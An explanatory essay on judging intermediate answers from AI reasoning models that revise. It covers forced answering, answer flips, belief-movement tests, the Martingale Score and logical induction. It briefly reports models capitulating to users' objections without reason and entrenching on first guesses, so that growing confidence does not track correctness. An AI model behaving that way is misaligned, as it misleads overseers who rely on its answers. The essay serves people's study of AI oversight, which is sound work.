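# When to trust an intermediate answer from an AI that keeps revising

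## What is an intermediate answer, and what can an overseer do with one?

An intermediate answer is the answer an AI system would give if it stopped before finishing its work. Current systems can spend seconds or hours on a single question, and the answer after two minutes may differ from the answer after thirty. The overseer is the person or system that decides whether to accept, question or act on an intermediate answer.

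### Systems that revise

Many of these systems are reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models, explains that a model that answers in a single pass has no room to do scratch work or change its approach halfway. With a trace, the model can restate the question, try an approach, check an intermediate result and drop an approach that fails. OpenAI says its own models' traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Developers can set an effort level that makes the model reason more or less.

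An AI agent is a model that can also act by running programs, searching files and editing documents, often over many rounds. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figure that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. These hours usually measure how long the task would take a person, which can be quite different from the agent's running time. Anthropic made this point about the time figures of the evaluator METR, as quoted in the newsletter Latent Space. In Anthropic's logs from its coding agent, Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

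Other systems assemble an answer from many smaller ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by asking copies of a model smaller questions, and the model then learns to imitate the combined answer. The main answer can then change because one subanswer changed.

### A code review that flips twice

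Suppose a software team asks a reasoning model to review a change to its login code and judge whether the change is safe to release. The model's answer is "safe" after 2 minutes, "unsafe" after 10, and "safe" again after 30. This is a realistic use of long reasoning, since OpenAI lists security and code review among the uses of its extra-high effort setting, though it advises developers to choose that setting only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

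A flip is a change of answer between two points. It is corrective if a wrong answer becomes right, harmful if a right answer becomes wrong, and neither if one wrong answer replaces another. The code review contains two flips, and because only two answers are possible, one flip must be corrective and the other harmful. The overseer can't tell which is which from the three answers alone. If the code change is safe, the model had switched from the right answer to the wrong one by minute 10 and later switched back. If the code change is unsafe, the model had found the flaw by minute 10 but later returned to the wrong answer.

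### How anyone gets to see an intermediate answer

Much of the research on intermediate answers relies on forced answering, which means cutting a trace at some point and making the model answer from what it has written so far. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this sentence by sentence. They kept the first *i* sentences of an *n*-sentence trace, added the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and recorded what the model produced. Repeating this for every *i* from 0 to *n* gives a trajectory of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. A flip is a change from one answer to the next.

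Only some flips last. In an illustration from the same paper, a model facing a multiple-choice question switches from C to B and soon back to C, and only later moves to D and stays there. Datta and colleagues call a flip transient if the model leaves its answer for at most three sentences before returning to it. To filter out such flips, they accept a new answer only after it has held for a set number of sentences in a row. The code review looks like a transient flip, but we can't tell from three readings in half an hour whether "unsafe" lasted for one sentence or for fifteen minutes.

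Forcing a model to answer also interferes with what is being measured. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut the trace and appended a line beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". A model interrupted halfway through a calculation may not have had an answer yet, so its response could be little more than a guess. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a partial remedy, recording the model's probabilities for all the options to distinguish a near-tie from a settled choice.

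Researchers can instead read what the model has already written, without forcing an answer. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, uses what it calls a passive readout, which looks for a diagnosis already stated in the saved text. *Reasoning Theater* also gives the partial trace to a separate monitor model, which predicts the final answer or returns "N/A" if the text does not yet settle it. Reading and forcing can give different results for the same trace, because a model forced to answer will usually name a diagnosis even if its text contains none.

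An overseer who uses a commercial model can seldom do any of this properly. Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model, or an empty field, but never the raw trace. OpenAI's programming interface does not show the reasoning tokens either. Users can, however, get an early answer from the product itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a response may begin while the model is still reasoning, with more detail to follow. Google's Gemini app has an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short, but it isn't clear which model then answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) quotes a Google vice president as saying that the quick answer comes from the 3 Flash model, whereas Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* reports that the button does not switch models. If a different model answers, the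 user gets a quick second opinion and learns nothing about where the original reasoning had got to.

### Why the answer changed

Between minute 10 and minute 30 the code review went from "unsafe" to "safe". The words alone don't reveal what happened in between.

The model may have new evidence, perhaps because it ran the team's tests and they passed. The later answer would then rest on a fact about the code that the model did not have at minute 10. Claude models can reason between tool calls, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes models that keep reasoning while a tool runs and take in its result when it is ready.

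The model may also have revised its answer just by thinking more about the same evidence. It may have reread the change it was reviewing and noticed a check it had overlooked, or it may have reasoned its way into dismissing a real flaw. An overseer who sees only the flip can't tell which happened.

The remaining cause is pressure from someone else. Suppose the author of the change saw "unsafe" and objected, and the model backed down. Capitulation means giving up an answer because someone objected, without a good reason to change it. Developers know that models tend to agree with people. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 Sol model in August 2026, it advertised that the model now offers a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". That product announcement doesn't show how often the model still gives way.

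A user's message can contain evidence, pressure or both, and many real messages mix the two. GPT-6 accepts corrections and changed requirements while it works, and TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT* describes users adding context partway through a long answer and watching the model adjust without restarting. A message such as "the gateway rejects expired logins before this code runs" contains a claim the model could check, while "Are you sure?" contains almost no information. An overseer who knows what caused a revision at least knows where to look next, whether that is the test results, the argument in the trace (if it is visible) or the message just before the answer changed.

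### More computation can mean several things

"Let it think longer" is ambiguous too, because there are different ways to spend extra computation on a question.

One option is to lengthen the existing trace. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a blunt way to do this, called budget forcing. Whenever the model is about to end its reasoning, the software suppresses the end marker and can add the word "Wait", so the model continues. The method can also end the reasoning early and make the model give its "current best answer", which is the same as forced answering.

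Another option is to sample new traces. The model starts over several times, and a rule picks among the results. The simplest rule is to take the most common answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this as efficient until the problems that the model can already solve fairly often are used up. After that, each further success tends to need exponentially more attempts, which is the reason for putting more computation into individual answers.

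The last option is to challenge the answer by asking the model to criticise it and revise it if necessary. Self-criticism is further thought about the same evidence, but a challenge from a user may put pressure on the model to change its answer.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared single attempts with sampling and with self-criticism. On 60 mathematics problems, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 in one attempt, 48 when it criticised and revised its answer, and 52 when it chose among three fresh attempts. On 160 tasks in simulated apps, it completed 78 in one attempt but only 55 when it reviewed its own progress every two steps. Each task ran once per setting, so the gain of two mathematics problems from self-criticism means very little, but the drop of 23 app tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

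Their paper also sets out the arithmetic of revision. Let *p* be the share of initial answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that revision spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*

which is positive only when *p* is less than *r*/(*r* + *d*). Suppose revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. It then helps a model that starts below 75% accuracy and hurts one that starts above it, even though it is three times as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one.

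### What the overseer can do

At minute 2, minute 10 or minute 30 the overseer of the code review has four options.

**Accept the answer.** The team releases the change on "safe" or rejects it on "unsafe", and the review is over.

**Letting the model continue** takes time and costs money, since both Anthropic and OpenAI charge for reasoning that the customer never sees. OpenAI also warns that a run may reach its token limit before any visible answer appears, and recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start out.

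The overseer can **check the answer by other means**, looking for evidence outside the trace, for instance by running tests or asking a colleague to read the change. In a study by Yang and colleagues, five models each attempted 100 programming problems and produced up to three candidate programs per problem. When the same model read its candidates and picked one, 376 of the 500 final submissions were correct, compared with 453 when the researchers picked the program that passed the most public example tests. Much of that gap arose because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping any available program in those cases would have made 61 more submissions correct, leaving the tests ahead by 16.

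The team can **withhold action**, keeping the change out of the live system whatever the current answer is, whether or not the model keeps working. This option matters most where actions are hard to undo. Yang and colleagues could discard a bad mathematics answer and generate another, but in their app tasks each action altered the environment, so their agents compared plans before carrying out only one. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6 similarly suggests prompting the model to finish all the reversible work first, so that the user's approval of a concrete result is the final step before anything goes live.

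These are easy to combine. The team can hold the release and start the tests while the model keeps working. Experienced Claude Code users also seem to have come to combine approaches. In Anthropic data reproduced by Latent Space, automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 50% among experienced users, who also interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new users do.

### Two simple views

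An overseer without much time will want a rule of thumb, and two come readily to mind.

According to the stability view, an answer deserves trust once it stops changing. If a long stretch of further reasoning hasn't changed the answer, more reasoning seems unlikely to change it. People treat a sum that comes out the same twice in much the same way. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure. Software prompts the model for an answer after each sentence of its reasoning and ends the reasoning when the same answer has come back a fixed number of times in a row. The procedure is attractive largely because it needs no answer key, which an overseer in real work doesn't have.

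According to the latest-answer view, the most recent answer is best because it rests on the most thought. By minute 30, the model can draw on everything it had written by minute 10, including the argument for "unsafe", and has had twenty more minutes to look for mistakes in it. Developers sell extra reasoning for much the same reason. OpenAI, for example, promises "higher quality responses" at higher effort in its guide.

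At minute 30, the team can release the change if it follows the latest-answer view. If it follows the stability view, it should wait, because the answer has only just returned to "safe" and may not hold. Which view is right depends on how models behave. The stability view assumes that right answers settle and wrong ones keep changing, so it would fail with a model that consistently repeats one mistake. The latest-answer view assumes that models change wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

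## How much should a sound reasoner's estimate move as it thinks?

To judge the stability view or the latest-answer view, an overseer first needs to know how an error-free reasoner's estimates would move. Probability theory describes this fairly exactly.

Suppose the model reviewing the login code gives a probability instead of a verdict. At minute 2 it puts the chance that the change is safe at 60%, and it is about to run a check that is equally likely to move the estimate to 90% or 30%. Those average to 60%, so 60% is the right figure to report now, even though the check will change it. If the model's expected final estimate is instead 80%, it already has grounds for 80% and should report that now. A sound reasoner's expected future estimate equals its present one, which is called the martingale property. Revision is normal, and even a large revision can be sound if the reasoner could not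 have predicted it.

The property constrains the average of the model's later estimates, but not how often they rise or fall. A model at 90% might have a nine-in-ten chance of rising to 97% and a one-in-ten chance of falling to 27%, which still averages 90%. So an overseer who sees confidence rise slightly in most traces has not yet found a fault. The property also applies only to predictions based on what the reasoner knew. Someone who has already watched the tests fail can predict that the model's estimate will drop, but that doesn't mean the model reasoned badly.

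### Movement has to pay for itself in certainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the property into a quantity that an outsider can add up. For a yes-or-no question with estimate *p*, they measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at either certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a Bayesian (a reasoner that updates by the rules of probability), the two must match on average:

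expected movement = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

The proof takes one line of algebra. If an estimate goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

When the reasoner's estimate is *p*, 2*p* − 1 is fixed, and the martingale property makes *p* − *q* average zero. Movement therefore equals the fall in uncertainty on average, both for each step and for any run of steps. In the example above, the step from 60% to 90% or 30% has a movement of 0.09 either way. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at 0.09 or 0.21, an average of 0.15, so it also falls by 0.09 on average.

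A reasoner that starts at 50% and ends in certainty reduces its uncertainty by 0.25, so its movement must average 0.25. Here are two ways the code review could go from 50% to certainty.

| Trace | Estimate that the change is safe | Squared steps | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | 0.01 five times | 0.05 |
| Swinging | 50, 80, 20, 80, 100% | 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 | 0.85 |

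A sound reasoner could produce either the calm trace or the swinging one. Suppose the review is a series of checks, each of which either passes or finds a fatal flaw. With suitable odds, the estimate rises by ten points at every pass and drops to zero at the first flaw. Half of these reviews pass every check. The other half hit a flaw, and their drops are large enough to bring the average movement over all reviews to exactly 0.25. In their 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin use a similar case, a politician who wins by getting through a campaign without a gaffe, to show that nobody can reject a single stream of beliefs for moving too little.

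Too much movement is only slightly easier to catch. Movement is never negative and has to average 0.25, so at most 0.25/0.85 of sound traces, or about 29%, can have a total of 0.85 or more. That bound is too weak to rule out a sound reasoner in the case of the swinging review. To reject one trace at the usual 5% level, this argument requires a total of 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower the cutoff to 2.69 with a more careful proof, and their numerical work suggests the true figure is nearer 1.31.

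Averages over many traces are far more informative than a single trace, because sharp drops and steady rises should offset one another. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 people had made about 291 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second half. Estimates from an algorithm that tracks each baseball team's chance of winning during a game moved about 7% too little. An overseer with a few hundred logged traces on questions that were later settled could run the same calculation on a model.

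Sparse readings don't invalidate this calculation, because the identity holds for whichever moments the overseer samples. Noisy readings distort it, since an estimate that jumps because of how it was elicited, and then jumps back, adds movement without removing uncertainty. Forced answering is noisy in this way, so excess movement in a model's forced answers could come partly from the forcing. The identity doesn't show whether swings go with wrong answers, which has to be measured.

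The identity also gives a reason to distrust an estimate that moves little. Augenblick and Rabin model confirmation bias as giving one's prior belief too much weight at each update. If the bias is strong enough, the reasoner keeps moving in the direction of its first piece of evidence, regardless of what arrives later. It moves less than a Bayesian would and ends up more certain.

### Thinking without new evidence

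All this assumes that evidence keeps arriving. A model that only rereads the same code receives no new evidence, and a textbook Bayesian in that position would have nothing to revise, because it would already have worked out everything that follows from what it knew. Real reasoners have to compute those consequences, but they can still assign sensible probabilities to things that are already fixed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes such a probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, who might give a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of π is even.

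Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, tried to carry the martingale property over to this kind of thinking. A heuristic estimator, written G, is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression *Y* and a set of arguments Π about it, and returns a best guess of its value. The arguments play the part of evidence. The property they want, iterated estimation, is that for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

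G( G(*Y* | Π) | Π′ ) = G(*Y* | Π′)

If the estimator has considered only the arguments in Π′, its current estimate should also be its guess at what it would estimate after considering all the arguments in Π.

Their example is *Y*, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any computation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact answer. At the start, the estimator's best guess of its own final estimate should have been 90. That was 12 too high, but the estimator had no information then that justified a lower guess.

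The movement identity also applies here, because Augenblick and Rabin extend it from probabilities to estimates of a quantity by replacing *p*(1 − *p*) with variance. A digit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 has a variance of 8.25, so the expected squared movement over the twenty steps is 165. The actual digits give 185, which is within ordinary chance variation.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a good estimator ought to have this property, but they have neither an estimator that does nor a formal version of the principle that satisfies them. An algorithm could satisfy the equation by recognising when a question concerns its own later estimate and returning its present one, while reasoning badly about everything else. They leave open whether their other requirements, such as respecting proofs, would rule this out. They also tried a more concrete condition, that errors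 average out over a specified collection of problems. In one simple-looking setting, they proved that combining two estimates accurately in a linear way is #P-hard, which means no efficient algorithm for it is known. In another, the accurate combination sometimes gave negative values for a quantity that could not be negative.

They also raise a difficulty that matters for reading a trace. Suppose *Y* is a sum of positive and negative terms, and someone supplies an argument that works out only the positive ones. Should the estimator return the inflated total, or is it responsible for detecting that the argument is cherry-picked? A trace that lists every reason to call the login change safe and no reason to doubt it poses the same problem. Even if each reason is valid, anyone who knew how the reasons were chosen could have predicted that the estimate would rise.

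### Do language models revise predictably?

A model's probabilities can drift even without any reasoning. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same common-sense question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, and recorded the probabilities it gave the options each time. The model received no new information between answers, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same. Instead, they shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The settled probabilities were better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the model was right, but Kim and colleagues suspect that they settled because the model's own past answers accumulated and increasingly determined the next one.

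The most direct study of reasoning is by He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. They were looking for entrenchment, a tendency to move further towards what one already believed, whatever the evidence. If *b* is the estimate before a stretch of reasoning and Δ*b* is the change during it, they fit a straight line across many questions:

Δ*b* = β₁*b* + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score is β₁, the slope of the change in an estimate against the present estimate. For a sound reasoner it should be zero, since the present estimate should not predict the change. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise relative to low ones.

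He et al. used questions from three domains: forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments), and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, all now well behind the best systems. Each model reasoned either in a single chain of thought or by debating a copy of itself. The researchers gave it no special instruction, told it to think critically, or told it to argue only for its existing belief. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step.

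With a single chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Averaging the 18 published scores for each combination gives:

| Domain | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.06 | 0.14 |

(For paper acceptance with a chain of thought, He and colleagues report 0.086, which matches the average if the minus signs are dropped.) These slopes are small, but they apply to each step of reasoning. At 0.04 a step, two forecasts that start 20 points apart would be about 30 points apart after ten steps, if the slope held throughout.

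They then compared the slopes with accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Setups with steeper slopes in either direction had worse scores. For forecasting with a chain of thought, a slope of zero went with a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 went with a score worse than 0.25. They could not show the same link for paper acceptance, which they attributed to noise in the conference's decisions.

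### Is the slope really entrenchment?

A model that starts too cautiously would produce the same pattern. Suppose it reports 65% when the reasons it already has support 80%, and 35% when they support 20%. As it writes, its estimates move to 80% and 20%, so the high ones rise and the low ones fall. Even slight caution has this effect. Reporting 79% for 80% and 21% for 20% gives a slope of about 0.03 in a single step. This still breaks the martingale property, because a reasoner that can foresee the 80% should report it immediately. But here, unlike with entrenchment, the later figure is the better one for the overseer to use.

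Augenblick and Rabin meet the same ambiguity in their own model. Underreacting to evidence and overweighting one's prior, as in confirmation bias, both produce too little movement for the uncertainty removed. Underreaction leaves the reasoner less certain than the evidence warrants, while strong confirmation bias leaves it more certain. Telling them apart therefore requires looking at accuracy. The accuracy results lean towards entrenchment, because a model that was merely cautious at the start ought to finish with accurate estimates. This evidence is limited, since the Brier comparison is between setups, and He and colleagues found a small average movement towards the truth within traces. Checking the calibration of the first and last estimates on the same questions would be a better test.

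The judge model is the other possible cause. Random error in its readings can't be the explanation, because it lowers the slope. If the judge reads an estimate too high, the next reading will probably be lower, so high readings tend to be followed by falls. With starting estimates that typically vary by 25 points and reading errors of 5 points, this lowers the slope by about 0.04. Random error could therefore be hiding entrenchment in the forecasting results.

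Hindsight is more worrying. He and colleagues gave the judge all the steps of a trace at once and asked it to fill in a probability for each, including one for before the reasoning began. The instructions told it to use only the steps up to that point, but it could see how the argument ended. Imagine two sound traces that both start at 50%, one rising to 90% and the other falling to 10%. A judge that lets a little of the ending leak backwards might put the starts at 54% and 46%. The higher start now precedes the rise, and the slope is positive although neither reasoner did anything wrong. In general, if a share *k* of each step leaks into the reading before it, a sound reasoner gets a slope of

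*k*(1 − *k*)*V*ₛ / (*V*ₚ + *k*²*V*ₛ)

where *V*ₚ is the variance of the true estimates and *V*ₛ that of the steps. If the estimates vary by 25 points and the steps by 10, a leak of one third gives about 0.035, nearly the whole forecasting average.

He and colleagues also prompted the judge, GPT-4o, to give its own belief as an independent observer. The scores may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to a one-sided text, and a reader that counts a repeated argument as new evidence will drift towards whatever the text repeats. The researchers checked the judge against other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But those raters did the task in the same way, so any hindsight they shared with GPT-4o would have raised the agreement.

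Some of the results are hard to explain by the judge alone. In forecasting with a chain of thought, the average slope was 0.06 when the model had to argue for its existing belief, 0.03 with no instruction and 0.02 when it had to think critically. The judge was the same throughout, and entrenchment would produce this order. The paper acceptance results fit this pattern less well. They included the only three negative chain-of-thought scores, all under the instruction to argue one side, where entrenchment should have been strongest. DeepSeek R1 was markedly less entrenched than the other models. It was the only one in the table that its developer had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so the averages may overstate the problem in today's reasoning models.

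Evidence that doesn't rely on a judge supports the same conclusion. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) applied forced answering to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and tracked the probability of the answer it eventually gave. Some rise was inevitable because the tracked answer was, by definition, the one the model ended up choosing. But the probability rose about as fast when that answer was wrong as when it was right, so growing confidence was almost useless for telling the two apart. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible mechanism called hypothesis lock-in, in which the model draws a first guess and then writes its reasoning conditional on that guess, so it is unlikely to produce text that contradicts it. This is an idealised account of how such systems generate text, and models do change course in many real traces.

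Reasoners that search for evidence may do better. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), agents that recorded their current forecast as they did research generally had better Brier scores on their last forecast than on their first. He et al. excluded evidence searches from their study, so the two findings are compatible.

A low Martingale Score does not guarantee sound reasoning either. A model that never moved from its first guess would score zero, and so would one that drifted towards "safe" by the same amount on every question, because β₀ would absorb the drift. An answer can therefore be stable because the model weighed the evidence or because it stopped doing so. If the code reviewer had put "safe" at 70%, 80% and 90% on its three readings, someone applying the stability view would have accepted the answer, even though a model locked into its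 first guess could have produced the same three numbers.

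## Can a reasoner know that no further thought will change its answer?

Suppose someone asks a reasoner whether a computer program will ever stop. The reasoner starts the program and answers "it never stops", switching to "it stops" only if it sees the program stop. This method changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one. But while the program is still running, the reasoner can't tell whether its current answer is final, because the program might still stop.

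A cleverer reasoner could recognise from their code that some programs never stop, such as one that only repeats the same line. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly predict whether every program will stop. If one could, someone could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the method would be wrong about that program. A reasoner that could always announce when its answer was final would be such a method, since anyone could wait for the announcement and read off the answer.

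### Right in the end

Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold published papers in 1965 on methods that are correct in the limit. Such a method may give many wrong answers first, but it must settle on the right one after finitely many changes. It does not have to signal that it has settled. Even by this standard, no method can answer some questions, such as whether any given program stops on every possible input.

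A bound on changes of mind is a limit, fixed in advance, on how many times a method can change its answer. If the question is whether one program stops, the bound is one. If the question is whether exactly one of two programs stops, the bound is two, because the reasoner starts with "no", changes to "yes" when one program stops, and returns to "no" if the other stops too. If the question is whether an even number of *n* programs stop, the answer can change *n* times.

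The reasoner can know that it has finished only after it has made every change the bound allows. With two programs, the second "no" is final, but a reasoner at "yes" may wait forever without learning whether "yes" is right. If someone had proved that the model reviewing the login code could change its answer at most twice and would end up right, "safe" at minute 30 would be final, even though the model had only just returned to it. Nobody has such a proof for a language model.

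Being correct in the limit is also a weak guarantee, because it doesn't constrain the earlier answers. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of a reasoner that assigns probability 0 to every mathematical statement until it finds a proof, and then assigns 1. Every provable statement eventually gets the right probability, but until the reasoner finds a proof, it is certain that the statement is false. An overseer using an intermediate answer needs a reasoner whose early answers are also somewhat reliable.

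### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues designed a reasoner with better early answers by imagining a stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems each day, while trading programs read the prices and place orders.

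Prices are unreasonable if a trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever. A trader can buy one share a day, and once the theorem prover publishes a proof, each new share brings a profit of 50 cents. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit like this. (A trader is efficient if its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.)

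Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. Each day it merges a growing collection of traders into one, then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. These prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary smoothly with the price. If a trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, it does neither at some price in between.

Many statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so a market that paid out only on proofs would price provability instead of truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" consistent with the theorems published so far. Under each assignment, a share in a statement and a share in its negation are together worth $1. If their prices keep adding up to 80 cents, a trader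 can buy both and profit without knowing which is true.

The same kind of argument shows that no price can swing forever. Suppose a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least 20 cents each time and never owning more than one share. The trader's profits would grow without limit, which is impossible against a logical inductor. Each price therefore settles at $1 if the statement is provable, at $0 if it is disprovable, and somewhere in between otherwise.

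Logical inductors also learn from patterns before any proof arrives. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and running it on input *n* might take far more than *n* days. After seeing enough results, a logical inductor gives a high probability by day *n* to the claim that the output for input *n* will be 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying many earlier ones. So an early answer can deserve confidence long before anyone can prove it.

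The reasoner also learns to trust its later beliefs over its present ones. Its current probability for a statement comes to match the future probability it expects, which is an approximate version of the martingale property. If it assumes that it will later give a statement more than 95%, it gives the statement roughly 95% or more under that assumption, even if it otherwise finds the statement unlikely. Some paradoxical statements are exceptions, such as "next week, the reasoner will give this statement a probability below 50%". If next week's probability is 50% or higher, the statement is false, so the reasoner is right not to defer to that probability.

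This is good theoretical support for the latest-answer view, but only for a reasoner whose revisions leave nothing for an efficient trader to exploit. The language models that He and colleagues tested seemed to revise in partly predictable ways, which a trader could exploit. Even a logical inductor has to learn this trust, which can take a very long time.

### Nobody can compute how long to wait

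The price of every provable statement settles at $1, so there is a day after which it stays above 99 cents. *Logical Induction* proves that no algorithm can work out that day in advance for every provable statement, however well designed the logical inductor is.

Suppose there were such an algorithm. Given any statement and any tolerance, it returns a deadline, and if the statement is provable, its price stays within the tolerance of $1 from then on. The proof turns this algorithm into a method for something impossible:

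1. Take any statement and run two searches side by side. The proof search looks for a proof of the statement. The price search tries every tolerance and every day after the matching deadline, looking for a day when the price still falls short of $1 by at least the tolerance.
2. If the statement is provable, the proof search eventually succeeds. The price search never does, because the deadlines are correct for provable statements.
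3. If the statement is not provable, the proof search never succeeds. But the price then settles below $1, say at 90 cents. With a tolerance of 5 cents, the price search will find a day after the deadline when the price is still below 95 cents.
4. Exactly one search succeeds in every case, and it reveals whether the statement is provable. No algorithm can decide this for every statement in a theory that can describe computer programs, so the deadline algorithm cannot exist.

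Step 3 relies on the price of an unprovable statement settling below $1. It must, for the same reason that the price of a statement nobody can disprove can't sink towards zero. If that price did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth $1. With a statement that nobody can prove, a trader could make the opposite trade by selling shares as the price approached $1.

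Waiting is still informative. If a program never stops, a logical inductor learns not to expect it to stop within any number of steps that an algorithm could specify. *Logical Induction* also cites Cristian Calude and Michael Stay's 2008 paper "Most programs stop quickly or never halt". A long run without stopping can therefore be good evidence that a program will run for ever. But for questions of this kind, this doesn't give the stability view a general rule for how long an answer must hold before it is final.

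If the axioms cannot prove that an endless program is endless, the probability that the logical inductor assigns to "it stops" settles above zero, so the inductor never becomes certain. The crude reasoner described at the start is exactly right about such programs because it answers "never stops" from the beginning, but it gives the same answer for a program that is about to stop.

### The order of discovery matters

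Researchers can model a Bayesian that is still working out the consequences of what it knows by having it treat each newly proved theorem as evidence. *An Untrollable Mathematician* recounts Abram Demski's proof that someone who chooses which theorems to show this reasoner, and in what order, can push its belief up and down as often as they like while telling it only true things.

The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes these assumptions about the reasoner:

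- An algorithm can compute its probabilities.
- Its probabilities obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- It gives no theorem of arithmetic a probability of zero.
- When it sees a theorem, it updates on the theorem being true and ignores how anyone chose it.

Let *x* be a statement that the reasoner is unsure about. The reasoner must consider some theorem *t* at most 50% likely if *x* is true. Otherwise, assuming *x*, it would give every theorem a probability above 50% and every disprovable statement a probability below 50%, because the negation of a disprovable statement is a theorem. An algorithm could then separate all the theorems from all the disprovable statements by comparing these probabilities with 50%, which logicians have proved is impossible.

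The manipulator now reveals that *x* implies *t*. This is true, because *t* is a theorem and so follows from anything. The reasoner has to discard the cases in which *x* is true and *t* is false, which hold at least half of the probability of *x*. It discards none of the cases in which *x* is false. In symbols,

P(*x* and *t*) / P(not *x*) ≤ ½ × P(*x*) / P(not *x*)

so the odds of *x* at least halve. Mathematicians may react in a similar way when they learn that the axiom of choice implies that a ball can be divided into pieces that form two balls of the same size. The consequence seems so unlikely that they may become less confident in the axiom.

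The manipulator can repeat this with new theorems. If each one halves the odds, a belief that starts at 50% falls to 33%, 20% and 11%, and after ten theorems it is below 0.1%. Theorems of the form "not *x* implies *t*" raise it again. If each doubles the odds, ten of them return the belief to 50% and ten more raise it above 99.9%. If *x* has a proof or disproof, the swings end when the reasoner sees it, but until then the manipulator can make the belief as wrong as it wants.

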